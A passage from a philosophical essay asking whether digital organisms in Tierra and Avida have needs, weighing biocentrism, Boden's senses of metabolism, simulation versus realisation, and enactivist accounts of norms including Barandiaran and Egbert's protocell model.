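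Suárez Pascal (2013), in *What's in a (natural) valuation?*, criticises Bedau on similar grounds. He agrees that real teleology requires values, but he thinks Bedau is wrong to treat selection as a device that assigns them.

The best reply in the programs' favour is that this objection also applies to bacteria. The same five steps lead to the conclusion that a bacterium's swimming machinery is for reaching food, and here too "made more of" explains the machinery's spread just as well as "was good for" does. Most people still think that a starving bacterium is badly off. If selection is their only reason, they should say the same about a Tierran program without processor time. Selection alone doesn't separate the two cases, so anyone who grants needs to the bacterium but not to the program has to point to some other difference. Defenders of organisational accounts believe they have found one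 in the way a bacterium maintains itself, a claim that later sections examine.

### What people might owe to digital organisms

Biocentrists hold that being alive is enough for moral standing, which means deserving consideration for one's own sake. In *Biocentrism and artificial life*, Attfield (2012) holds that all living creatures have moral standing, though not necessarily equal moral significance. For Attfield, this includes organisms produced by breeding, genetic engineering or synthetic biology, so being made by people doesn't count against an organism.

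If all living things have moral standing, as Attfield's principle holds, and Tierran programs are living things by Ray's definition, then Tierran programs have moral standing, provided that "living" means the same in both premises. But a biocentrist presumably values living things because they can flourish or come to harm, and something that meets Ray's definition doesn't obviously have that capacity. The philosopher John Basl has argued that even if present machines have interests that don't depend on having a mind, people need not take those interests into account.

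Witkowski and Schwitzgebel are more sympathetic, but their conclusions are conditional. They argue that artificial living systems made of unfamiliar materials may still come to deserve as much consideration as animals or even humans, if they are sophisticated enough in other respects. They also think that things can arguably go well or badly for a plant even if it feels nothing, since getting sunlight seems good for it and being eaten by a herbivore seems bad. If natural life has value of this kind, artificial life might too.

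None of these writers clearly says that the organisms in Tierra or Avida have needs. Bedau and Packard come closest, since they attribute a welfare to programs that already existed, the "bugs" in their own model. Ray claims that his programs are alive, Pennock claims that digital organisms evolve, and Agüera y Arcas makes a claim about purpose. Attfield's examples are products of breeding and biotechnology, and Witkowski and Schwitzgebel write mainly about systems that might exist later. A reader can combine parts of this literature to argue that Tierran programs need processor time, but none of these writers has defended that position.

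Ray thought that evolution in computers might lead to sentient beings. He described the existing systems as still in their "primordial state" and expected that any sentience they evolved would be so alien that people would struggle to recognise it. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend avoiding the creation of AI systems when it is unclear whether they would deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings. On most views, Tierra is far from being such an unclear case. They also argue that a programmer who did create something with moral standing would have special obligations to it, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet, because the programmer would be responsible for its existence and vulnerability.

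Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also consider whether life could matter morally without any consciousness. Most people take antibiotics without a thought for the bacteria, but we would not so casually destroy microbes found on another planet. They think it reasonable to hold that such microbes would have value independent of human ends, though our reluctance might come only from their scientific usefulness. If they do have such value, one possible reason is that destroying them would remove something unique, complex and remarkable from the universe. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that artificial organisms could some day have value for the same reason.

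This kind of value belongs mainly to a type of organism, whereas needs belong to individuals. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel observe that a single instance of software might be less valuable than something irreplaceable because software can be easy to copy, although they worry about extending that reasoning to people. Tierra already saves successful genotypes to disk. If all that mattered were preserving remarkable kinds of program, a saved copy of each would be enough, and the reaper could go on removing individuals.

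## Why using processor time may not count as metabolism

A bacterium feeds on sugar and uses the energy to keep itself going, while a Tierran program only gets turns on a processor. In *The Metaphor*, a page about Tierra, Ray calls processor time the analogue of the energy that drives the metabolism of organic life. If the analogy is close enough, a program that gets no processor time is starving.

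### How far the analogy goes

Processor time behaves like energy in several ways. A program can do nothing without it, its supply is limited, and programs that use it well leave more copies. Programs can also capture it from one another, which is why Ray describes hyper-parasites as subverting a parasite's "energy metabolism".

But processor time in Tierra is a count of instructions, which doesn't depend on how much energy the computer uses. Ray's laptop executed about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, and the larger computers he used for long runs executed about 60 million, so the ancestor's descendants fill the memory in about two minutes on the laptop and in 24 seconds on a larger machine. If both machines used the same random numbers, the same programs would be born and die in the same order. A program's prospects depend on its share of the instructions, however much electricity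 each one takes. A bacterium, by contrast, can do more with a food that yields more energy.

Unlike a cell, which can store energy, a Tierran program also cannot save an unused turn. A cell turns food into its own parts, but it is unclear what corresponds to matter in Tierra. Ray's 1991 paper compares memory to space, while *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* calls it the "material" resource. Space seems the better comparison, because the memory a program occupies exists before and after the program does.

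None of this spoils Tierra for experiments on evolution, which only require competition for something scarce. It does matter to whether the programs metabolise.

### Boden's three senses of metabolism

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden discusses Tierra in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998). She argues against "strong A-Life", the view that genuine life could exist in a purely virtual world. Enactivists reach a similar conclusion, but Boden is not an enactivist. She prefers the concept of metabolism to autopoiesis (self-production, described in the next section), partly because the founders of autopoietic theory credit every living thing with knowledge. Her argument is about what life is, and she does not derive norms from it.

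In Boden's weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist and persist as a single material system. Christopher Langton, who convened the first conference on artificial life, and Ray both point out that virtual creatures meet this condition, because unplugging the computers would destroy them, and Boden agrees. But the condition excludes very little, since a power cut also destroys an unsaved letter. Boden thinks "metabolism" normally implies collecting, storing and budgeting energy. A volcano depends on huge amounts of energy but does none of these, except metaphorically.

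The second sense adds that each creature has its own finite packet of energy, which it receives or collects and then uses up through its behaviour. When it has none left and can't get more, it stops acting and dies. Boden's example is a pair of robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that Grey Walter built around 1950. They moved about the floor on battery power and broke off whatever they were doing to recharge.

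Many programs also give their creatures energy levels. Some divide the energy between drives, so that a creature may have enough to mate but not to fight. Boden calls these energy packets "mere simulations", so in her view the programs do not metabolise in the second sense, although the tortoises do.

A Tierran program doesn't have even a simulated packet of energy. It gets a new slice of processor time each turn, however it used the last one. The Avida organisms in the sleep experiment are much closer to Boden's description, because they can die when their stored energy runs out. Whether they metabolise in the second sense depends only on whether a simulated packet can count as a packet of energy.

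In the third sense, which is closest to what biologists mean, an organism uses energy to build and maintain its body as well as to act. It has to make the molecules it consists of, and since every physical system tends towards disorder, it must keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. An organism that took in energy only when it needed it would be helpless in a shortage, so Boden expects evolution to favour storage. Storage requires reactions that convert energy into a storable form and release it later. These reactions probably produce waste, which further reactions must remove or make harmless.

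Battery robots don't metabolise in this sense, because people build and repair them. Boden concludes that, strictly speaking, they have no bodies. By the same test, an artificial leg isn't part of its wearer's body, however natural it feels. Software has no material body to maintain either.

| Sense of metabolism | Tierran program | Avida organism with stored energy | Battery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
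| Depends on energy | Yes, the computer needs power | Yes, the computer needs power | Yes |
| Has its own packet of energy to power behaviour | No, it gets a new slice every turn | Only if a simulated packet counts; for Boden it does not | Yes, the charge in its battery |
| Uses energy to build and maintain its own body | No, it builds copies and does not repair itself | No, for the same reason | No, people build and repair it |

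The Avida column applies Boden's criteria to a system that she does not discuss. The 1999 version of the paper reaches the same general verdicts, that some robots but no software metabolise in the second sense, and that no robots or software do in the third. Boden (2003), in *Alien life*, uses the three senses again to ask how we would recognise life beyond Earth. She doesn't require life to have the chemistry found on Earth, and allows that artefacts with an exotic biochemistry might be alive if they maintained themselves.

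### Simulation and realisation

Boden argues that software lacks the second kind of metabolism because its energy budget is simulated. In *Artificial Life*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1993) defends a general version of this inference, arguing that virtual life is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot. A simulation of the solar system may predict every orbit, but it contains no planets or gravity. The computer manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and the symbols stand for planets only because people interpret them that way, whereas a real furnace is hot whether or not anybody interprets it.

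Langton once asked Harnad to suppose that a computer encoded the whole early biosphere and simulated its evolution until a virtual Langton and a virtual Harnad were having the same conversation. Langton argued that any difference Harnad could name between real and virtual life could be added to the simulation. Harnad accepts that every property of the real biosphere might have a counterpart in the computer, but he denies that the counterpart is the property itself. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994), he observes that a virtual forest fire cannot spread to the rest of the world. He thinks people are more easily misled about life than about fire because they can observe burning but not being alive.

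Harnad credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with a similar view of virtual life. In *Learning from functionalism*, reprinted in Bedau and Carol Cleland's 2010 anthology, Sober points out that a computer can calculate what happens to a bridge under stress without being a bridge. But his example concerns computers used as aids to thought, like pencil and paper, and Ray did not use Tierra that way.

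Howard Pattee, who worked on the physical basis of life, had already asked for more care with such cases in "Simulations, Realizations, and Theories of Life", a paper in *Artificial Life*, the 1989 proceedings of Langton's first conference. Pattee blames many disputes about artificial intelligence on the use of computation in several roles, including as a simulation of thought and as a realisation of it. He thinks artificial life must keep these roles apart. A realisation is much the same as what Ray calls an instantiation, and making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it a realisation.

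The computer game Creatures is a clear example of simulated metabolism. Its animals, called norns, have 255 virtual chemicals and reactions that model how a body uses glucose. The game's main designer regarded norns as primitive forms of life. Boden replies that they contain no actual glucose or metabolism. Harnad's argument fits this case exactly, because the virtual glucose represents a substance that the norns don't contain.

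Tierra is different, because its slices of processor time don't stand for anything. Ray compares them to energy, but the system would work the same way without the comparison. So Tierra's budget is real rather than simulated, though it isn't a budget of energy. That rules out metabolism only if metabolism has to involve energy.

Pattee's later paper, *The Physics of Symbols*, supports this version of the objection. It lists Tierra among models of life and evolution that disregard elementary physical laws altogether. If that is the problem, making the program more accurate would not solve it.

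### The functionalist reply

Functionalists about life hold that whether something is alive depends on how its processes are organised, not on what it is made of. They can reply to Boden that the energy account in Avida works like a battery. Some of an organism's activities fill it and others drain it, and the organism stops when it is empty. Boden says that assigning "notional 'parcels' of computer power" within a program does not adequately model metabolism. But the computer really executes the instructions, and executing them for one organism takes time it could have used for another.

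A bank balance is usually just a number in a computer, but it is a real balance, and someone who has spent it cannot pay the rent. Similarly, an Avida organism that has used up its budget really does stop executing instructions. I think this answers the objection that the budget is unreal.

 It does not show that the budget is one of energy, and the functionalist has to add that this makes no difference.

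The addition has odd consequences. Suppose a clerk runs Tierra with pencil and paper, executing one instruction every ten seconds. The ancestor's first copy would take about two hours and twenty minutes. The programs would compete for the clerk's time, now the scarce resource, just as they would for processor time. A consistent functionalist will say that the paper programs metabolise if the electronic ones do. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the claim that either kind does.

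Boden argues against dropping metabolism from the criteria for life. She says that biology and biochemistry have reinforced the everyday assumption that it is essential, and that only someone who already holds an abstract, functionalist view of life has a reason to drop it. A functionalist can object that a definition that mentions biochemistry also assumes its conclusion, since it excludes software before anyone has looked at how the software works. The biological evidence that metabolism is essential is strong for material organisms, which have to resist decay, but weaker for virtual ones, because biologists have studied only material organisms.

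*Four Puzzles about Life* (Bedau, 1998) proposes judging theories of life by how well they explain living things and resolve puzzles about them, not by how well they fit our preconceptions. Metabolism still does well by that standard, because it explains why organisms eat, store food and excrete, and why they fall apart when they starve. An energy account in Avida can help explain why digital organisms evolve to sleep, but not how they hold together.

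Functionalists don't have to accept that these programs metabolise, either. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects the common view that minds like ours could exist in very different materials, and says that a functionalist can reject it too. A functionalist about life could similarly argue that metabolism requires a form of organisation in which a system uses a resource to rebuild the parts that obtain and use it. On that view, the programs in Tierra and Avida lack the required organisation because they do not rebuild themselves. If a program had to use processor time to repair its own decaying code, the functionalist could count this as metabolism, but Boden would not, because the program would still have no material body.

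### What follows about needs

Even if Boden is right that Tierran programs are not alive, this doesn't show that they have no needs unless only living things can have needs. Her argument doesn't establish that premise. Biocentrism doesn't either, because it is the view that life is sufficient for moral standing, not that it is necessary.

Harnad's view suggests a counterexample. He would extend human rights to a robot that could do everything a person can do, with objects as well as words, and whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from a person's. Such a robot might run on batteries and have a factory-made body, and it would then not be alive in Boden's third sense. Harnad leaves open whether a robot could match us so fully without being made of molecules like ours. If the robot could suffer, it would presumably need things for its own good, whether or not biologists called it alive.

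Metabolism in Boden's third sense can also be linked to needs more directly, without mentioning life. When a robot tortoise's battery runs flat, the tortoise stops moving but continues to exist, and recharging the battery restarts it. A bacterium that runs out of energy can no longer replace its parts and eventually breaks down. (Some spores may survive with no metabolic activity, and Boden allows for such interruptions.) The bacterium therefore requires energy to continue existing, while the tortoise requires it only to act.

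A Tierran program without processor time is more like the tortoise. Its code stays where it is, and if its turns resumed before the reaper killed it or a mutation altered it, it would continue from the instruction it had reached. So it does not need processor time to continue existing the way a bacterium needs energy.

This difference is real, but it doesn't yet show that the bacterium has a need. A candle flame also goes out without fuel, and few people think this is bad for the flame. The argument still requires a reason why a system that sustains itself has a stake in continuing to exist.

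## What enactivists require of a norm

Enactivists hold that mind and value begin in the self-producing activity of living things. They think they can explain why an organism has a stake in continuing to exist and a candle flame does not. They developed their account in several steps, and critics have attacked most of these steps.

### Existing by acting

In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas asked what makes an organism the same individual over time. A stone lasts because its matter stays together, but an organism keeps replacing its matter, so only its organisation lasts, and only for as long as it feeds and repairs itself. Jonas described this as a mixture of freedom and necessity, since the organism doesn't depend on any particular piece of matter but always needs more. In a passage that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, he concludes that "to be" is an organism's "intrinsic goal".

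The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a similar loop in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. Those components keep regenerating the network and form a boundary between it and its surroundings. In a cell, reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

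Maturana and Varela did not at first think that autopoiesis gave organisms purposes. They held that saying a cell makes a membrane *in order to* hold its contents together was only a convenient way to describe it. Varela later changed his mind. Weber and Varela (2002) argue in *Life after Kant* that organisms really do have purposes, and that these come from the way organisms produce themselves.

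Immanuel Kant held that people cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but that we cannot know whether purpose is really there. Many later biologists concluded that organisms only behave *as if* they had purposes. Weber and Varela think Kant could go no further because he could only speculate about self-organisation, whereas autopoiesis is an empirical theory of it. They also distinguish the purposes they mean from the apparent design that Darwin explained by natural selection. They argue, roughly, that an organism continually makes itself into an individual and can fail to do so. Events can help or hinder this process, so they have a value from the organism's point of view, and the organism has a purpose in maintaining itself.

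Barandiaran and Egbert use Kant to answer Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought", which this account seems to face. On their reading, a norm comes from what makes a thing's existence possible, not from what the thing happens to do. In their example, communication would be impossible if everybody lied all the time, so truthfulness is a norm of communication even though people often break it. Similarly, a cell that doesn't repair its membrane will soon stop existing as a cell, so membrane repair is a norm for the cell.

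A sceptic can reply that this supports only a conditional claim, that the cell must repair its membrane if it is to go on existing. Snow must stay below freezing to remain snow, but nobody thinks it ought to stay cold. Enactivists answer that snow does nothing to keep itself frozen, whereas a cell exists only because it keeps working to meet the conditions of its own existence. The argument therefore depends on whether this kind of activity can turn a condition of existence into a goal.

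Jonas relied partly on our own experience of being alive. We know what it is like to strive to keep going, and he thought this helps us recognise striving in other organisms. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward regard that inference as anthropomorphic. Maturana and Varela's original theory doesn't need the inference, because it explains how a cell holds together without crediting the cell with any concerns.

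Weber and Varela's position suggests the reply that human beings are organisms too, so a biology that leaves out the experience of striving leaves out something that at least one organism has. This is a good reason to think that purposes exist in nature, but a weaker reason to think that bacteria have them, because human striving might depend on a nervous system rather than on self-production.

### Better and worse before death

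Even if Weber and Varela are right, autopoiesis provides only one norm, which is to remain autopoietic. A sick bacterium still produces itself, so by this norm it is doing as well as a healthy one until it dies. Ezequiel Di Paolo raised this problem in 2005. He thought an organism's norms had to come in degrees.

Suppose somebody is walking across a plateau in the dark, and the only standard is not to fall off the edge. Every step except the one that takes them over meets that standard equally well, even a step towards the edge. For some of these steps to count as worse than others, the walker has to be able to tell which way the edge is and turn back.

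Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity to respond when it comes close enough to the limits of survival. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards a limit from those that lead away, and slows or reverses the dangerous ones. His definition requires this only "in some circumstances", so an adaptive organism can still die.

For enactivists, a system must do more than withstand disturbances to have a norm. A ball on a plateau that sloped down from its edge towards the middle would roll back to safety without distinguishing anything.

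Enactivists also require precariousness, meaning that a system's processes would run down without its own continued activity. A system that would last no matter what it did would have nothing to guard against. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that precariousness introduces an "ought". There is something the organism ought to do, whatever it is actually doing, and it ought to do this for itself, not for an observer.

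A candle flame is precarious, since it goes out unless its heat keeps melting and vaporising the wax. But it isn't adaptive, because it doesn't detect and respond to the danger of going out. Somebody could build a lamp with a sensor and a valve that released more fuel whenever the flame weakened. Enactivists require regulation to belong to the same self-producing organisation that it protects, so they would presumably say that the lamp still has no norms of its own, because the flame doesn't produce the sensor or the valve.

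### Three conditions of agency

Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas in a definition of an agent, a system that acts and doesn't merely take part in events. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this interaction according to norms of its own.

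Individuality excludes things that are units only because people treat them as units. A desk, a lamp and a computer may make up a workplace, but nothing about them separates the workplace from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that not every individual can depend on an observer, because the observer would then need another observer to count as an individual, and so on without end. Their argument shows that some individuals must be independent of observers, but not which ones. They think organisms qualify because organisms keep regenerating themselves and their boundaries.

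Interactional asymmetry is harder to define. It might seem that an agent is whatever supplies the energy for an action, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either. Someone who dives from a cliff and someone who falls from it move in much the same way for most of the descent, and gravity dominates both descents. The difference is that the diver brought the descent about. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations:

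$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and its environment influence each other. The third is asymmetrical because the system changes one or more of the conditions, $p$, during some period $T$, as the diver does by leaving solid ground. An agent makes such changes repeatedly and systematically, though not all the time.

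The asymmetry condition doesn't mention success or failure, so it can't distinguish an action from a spasm. For that, the normativity condition is necessary. Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three to several cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it acting as an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
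| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten's mother warms it, but the norm that makes warmth good for the kitten comes from its own body. Having needs therefore requires less than being an agent. A program could fail the asymmetry condition and still have needs, provided it was an individual with norms of its own.

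None of the three conditions mentions life or chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the kind of organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, applies the conditions to groups and to systems made up of people and machines. The conditions therefore don't rule out artificial systems, but such a system would have to produce its own individuality and norms, and a robot's ability to move around a room isn't enough to meet that requirement.

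### A cell that sets its own limits

The phrase "the limits of survival" doesn't specify where the limits are. Barandiaran and Egbert object that Di Paolo doesn't say how close to a limit is close enough, or how to measure a tendency. They also object that many models of adaptive behaviour specify the limits in advance and study only how the system stays within them. In their model of a protocell (a very simple cell), the limits follow from the cell's metabolism.

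The model combines all the chemicals of the metabolism into a single substance, $A$, and everything they need from outside into another, $F$, for food. Two units of $A$ can turn one unit of food into a third unit of $A$, and this reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile, $A$ decays into waste. With square brackets for concentrations, the amount of $A$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d[A]}{dt}=-\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6}+\frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2}-k_d[A]$$

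The three terms stand for the backward reaction, the production of new $A$ and decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set $k_b$ to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1. If food stays at 1.4, the terms balance when the concentration of $A$ is 0, about 1.76 or about 7.57. A cell that starts below the threshold of 1.76 loses $A$ faster than it produces it, until none is left. If it starts above the threshold, its concentration settles at about 7.57.

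The supply of food has a threshold too:

$$[F]_{\min}=\frac{2}{k_f}\sqrt{\frac{2k_bk_d}{3}}\approx 1.095$$

Below this level, no amount of $A$ can save the cell unless the food supply improves. The following examples use the same equation:

| $[A]$ | $[F]$ | Rate of change of $[A]$ | Result if food stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | +1.28 | Rises to 7.57 |
| 9 | 1.4 | −6.98 | Falls to 7.57 |
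| 1 | 1.4 | −0.38 | Falls to 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.53 | Falls to 0 |

A concentration of 3 is safe with plenty of food and fatal without it. A fall in concentration isn't always dangerous either, as the cell that starts at 9 shows. Whether the cell is in danger depends on both its internal state and its surroundings.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the possible combinations into regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay the same. In the precarious region, it is still alive but will die unless its surroundings change. In the terminal region, it will die however its surroundings change, perhaps because its membrane can't let food in fast enough.

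They then define a normative field. For each point in the precarious region, the field gives the smallest constant rate of increase in food that would bring the cell back to viability in time. A cell with little food but plenty of $A$ can recover with a slow increase, while a cell low on both needs a much faster one. The field provides the degrees of better and worse that autopoiesis alone lacks.

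An observer can therefore read the cell's norm from its dynamics. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the equation, the constants and a type of reaction that would have two stable states, but they didn't separately write a rule that food must stay above 1.095. If they had made $A$ decay twice as fast, the minimum would have risen to about 1.55, whether or not they wanted it to. A coffee machine's workings, by contrast, don't determine what counts as broken.

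The philosopher Nathaniel Barrett argues that enactivists leave it unclear what kind of value they are describing. Varela's earlier framework was proscriptive, meaning it specified only what an organism must avoid. Weber and Varela's talk of purpose seems to imply that the organism pursues something, and Barrett thinks that adding adaptivity and agency hasn't settled the question. Precariousness gives a system something to avoid, but it isn't obvious that it also gives the system a goal.

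In the protocell, the normative field is zero throughout the viable region. A cell that will survive with food at 1.4 has no reason, by this norm, to move somewhere with more food, although doing so would raise its stable concentration of $A$. The model therefore distinguishes degrees of danger but not degrees of flourishing.

Barandiaran and Egbert partly anticipate this problem. They note that a state may look viable in a coarse description but precarious in a more detailed one, since a real organism consists of many nested processes that can each run down. Some organisms may have almost no viable region and stay alive by moving between dangers. For such an organism, the field would nearly always favour some changes over others. But all its norms would still concern survival, so this is at best a partial answer to Barrett.

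### Following a norm and failing anyway

To add behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert place the cell in a landscape where food is most plentiful at one spot. It swims in a way inspired by the bacterium *E. coli*, moving straight ahead while the food concentration seems to be rising and turning in a random direction when it seems to be falling. Its measurements contain random errors, so it sometimes swims the wrong way.

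The cell's behaviour is scored by comparing its effect with the normative field. When the field requires more food, movement that increases the cell's food follows the norm, movement that reduces it violates the norm, and movement that has no effect on it is neutral. In the precarious region, however, a cell whose movement has no effect on its food will die.

Barandiaran and Egbert's scoring separates following the norm from surviving. In one run, a cell starts in the precarious region and heads towards the food. It turns away for a while, then reaches safety, leaves it and returns. The cell would have died without swimming, but Barandiaran and Egbert can still identify two mistakes along the way. Another cell starts further from the food and dies, even though it is moving in the right direction as it enters the terminal region.

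A simpler version of the model, in which the cell always swims straight towards the richest spot, makes this easier to calculate. At a distance $x$ from that spot, the food concentration is $2e^{-x^2}$. The cell approaches at a speed of $k_mx$, with $k_m=0.1$, so its food increases at the rate

$$\frac{d[F]}{dt}=2k_m[F]\ln\frac{2}{[F]}$$

Suppose two cells start where food is at 1.0, one with $[A]$ at 3 and the other with $[A]$ at 1.5. Both are precarious and swim equally fast. According to the equations, $[A]$ in the first cell falls to about 2.7 and then recovers. In the second, it falls below 1.09 after about 0.7 units of time. At that concentration even the richest spot couldn't sustain the cell, so it dies. Barandiaran and Egbert call the region where it started futile, because nothing the cell can do there will save it.

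Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argued in 2013 that enactivists see norms in processes that dispositions explain better. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water. If the water is already saturated, more salt won't dissolve, but the salt hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, we could say that the protocell has a disposition to swim towards food and that errors in its measurements sometimes interfere. We could then predict every movement without judging any of them to be wrong.

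Heras-Escribano and colleagues also draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that attributing norms to agents outside any society is paradoxical. Wittgenstein held that thinking you are following a rule is not the same as following it. In a community, other people can correct someone who gets a rule wrong. If a solitary organism follows a norm it established itself, it is hard to see what could make the organism mistaken.

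The protocell suggests an answer to the argument from Wittgenstein. Its chemistry determines how much food it needs, and the way it swims can't change that requirement. So what it does can differ from what it would have to do to survive, even without a community to compare the two.

The argument from dispositions is harder to answer, because Barandiaran and Egbert agree that norms don't cause anything and call them "virtual". The normative field consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and no mechanism inside the cell uses those facts. Citing a norm therefore doesn't help predict where the cell will go. It adds only the claim that swimming the wrong way is *worse for the cell*, and Heras-Escribano and colleagues want us to drop that claim.

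Barandiaran and Egbert admit another weakness. The cell's swimming depends on food alone, so it would swim the same way whether its metabolism was thriving or collapsing. They propose letting $[A]$ influence the swimming, so that the processes that establish the norm also help guide behaviour. Many species of bacteria adjust their movement to their metabolism. The modified cell would come closer to Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity, since it would respond to its own condition as well as to its surroundings.

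### A norm in a simulation

Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell is a computer program, yet in the same paper they say that artificial systems have so far had only derived norms. These claims are consistent because the norm belongs to the cell that the program represents. The numbers in the program stand for concentrations of chemicals, just as the virtual glucose in the game Creatures stands for glucose. When $[A]$ reaches zero, a real cell of this kind would have disintegrated, but the program can go on calculating zeros.

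The simulation also leaves out part of what makes that cell a candidate for having norms. Barandiaran and Egbert accept that a single self-promoting reaction may not be enough to make an individual, and that swimming controlled entirely by the surrounding food may not meet the asymmetry condition. Their protocell may therefore not be an agent by the standard of *Defining Agency*.

The equation doesn't show that survival is the good outcome. With food at 1.4, both 0 and 7.57 are stable, and an equation of the same form could describe a population of animals that dies out when too few are left to find mates. Survival counts as success only if there is an individual for which it can be good. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still holds that purposive systems, from protocells to human beings, require concepts such as norms, intentions and reasons. In the protocell model,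 the reader has to assume that there is an individual before the threshold can count as its norm.

The simulation makes the enactive theory more precise by showing how the limits of survival can follow from a system's own processes and how to measure behaviour against those limits. It leaves open the possibility that software can have norms, because a program might itself be precarious instead of representing something precarious. To find out whether a program is precarious, one would have to look at what keeps its processes going and what would happen to them if it stopped acting.

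## Tierra and Avida tested against the enactive conditions

Most enactivist writing on artificial systems is about robots and simulated creatures with evolved control systems. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, object that somebody outside such an agent still defines what it values. They want designers to create conditions in which an agent can generate and sustain its own identity. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, report a harsher view from Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues, who think evolved artificial systems cannot fully build themselves because their parts are inert. Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno, in *A Universal Definition of Life*, complain that computational models tend to disregard matter and energy.

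Neither Froese and Di Paolo nor Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues discuss Tierra or Avida. Writers who do discuss them have mostly used other criteria. For example, *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that Claus Emmeche judged Tierra against a checklist of the properties of life and had doubts about only three: its reproduction uses no matter, its metabolism is questionable and its stability is very weak. The verdicts below are therefore this report's own application of general enactive definitions.

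### The boundary and the parts

Tierran programs are easy to tell apart, but the operating system sets the boundaries between them. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution* (2015) describes both Tierra and Avida as hard-wiring robustness by preventing programs from writing to one another's memory. In *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010), by contrast, an autopoietic system has to produce its own boundary.

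A Tierran program has some influence over boundaries, since a mother requests its daughter's block of memory and determines its size. But once the operating system has granted the block, it needs no maintenance, whereas a cell that stopped making membrane molecules would eventually leak. Even if a program gets stuck in a loop that achieves nothing, other programs cannot write to its memory until the reaper removes it.

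Froese and Di Paolo also argue that evolutionary algorithms in general can't show how a system makes itself into an individual, because the experimenter decides in advance what the individuals are. Ray did this in Tierra by defining an individual as a protected block of memory with a processor. Evolution changed the blocks' size and contents, but the slicer and the reaper still operated only on the units he had defined.

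Programs in both systems produce other programs. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts autopoietic machines with "allopoietic" ones, which make something other than themselves, as a car factory makes cars. A Tierran program is an odd case because it makes another program of its own kind, but the copying does not renew or repair the mother program's own code.

Some enactive definitions are more abstract and seem easier for a program to meet. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define an autonomous system as several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. The processes must be operationally closed, meaning that each depends on at least one other process in the system. After its first copy, the Tierran ancestor repeats a cycle of requesting memory, copying its code and dividing.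 It can't copy without a block of memory, divide without a copy, or request a new block before it has divided. Read literally, the definition of closure fits this cycle.

The definition also fits a set of traffic lights in which each phase triggers the next, so closure in this thin sense can't be the source of an organism's norms. Di Paolo and Iizuka seem aware of this problem, since they say their definition may need refining to account for physical self-construction. A cell's processes make the molecules that carry them out, whereas the steps in Tierra's cycle make neither the mother's code nor the processor that runs it.

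Moreno's objection about inert parts applies here too. As Froese and Di Paolo quote the argument, natural systems begin with "intrinsically active elements" whose combinations can give rise to new activities. Ray thought machine instructions were such elements. He compared them to amino acids rather than nucleic acids because they are "chemically active" and manipulate bits and registers directly. But unlike an amino acid, which can react with molecules it touches, a Tierran instruction does nothing until a processor executes it. Ray could answer that amino acids do nothing without the laws of physics either. That answer depends on whether an operating system is comparable to physics, which I discuss below.

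### Decay, errors and removal

The best evidence that Tierran programs are precarious is that their code decays through background mutation. How much this matters depends on how long programs live. With Ray's usual settings, the system flips one bit for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and an 80-instruction program occupies 1/750 of the 60,000-instruction memory. A flip therefore lands in a given program about once every 7.5 million executed instructions. Virtual Life prints a log from which an average life of about 364,000 executed instructions can be calculated. If the same settings applied to that run, background mutation would hit only about one program in 20 before the reaper removed it.

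More importantly, a program does nothing to slow or reverse this decay. If the slicer skipped one program for a while, mutation would damage its code no faster than before. So the code is perishable but not precarious in the enactive sense, because the program's activity doesn't preserve it.

Copying does preserve the *genotype*. Undamaged daughters replace damaged mothers, and a type of program can far outlast any one copy. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution* distinguishes the robustness of an individual from that of a population over evolutionary time. Copying makes the lineage robust but not its members, which last only until something removes or breaks them.

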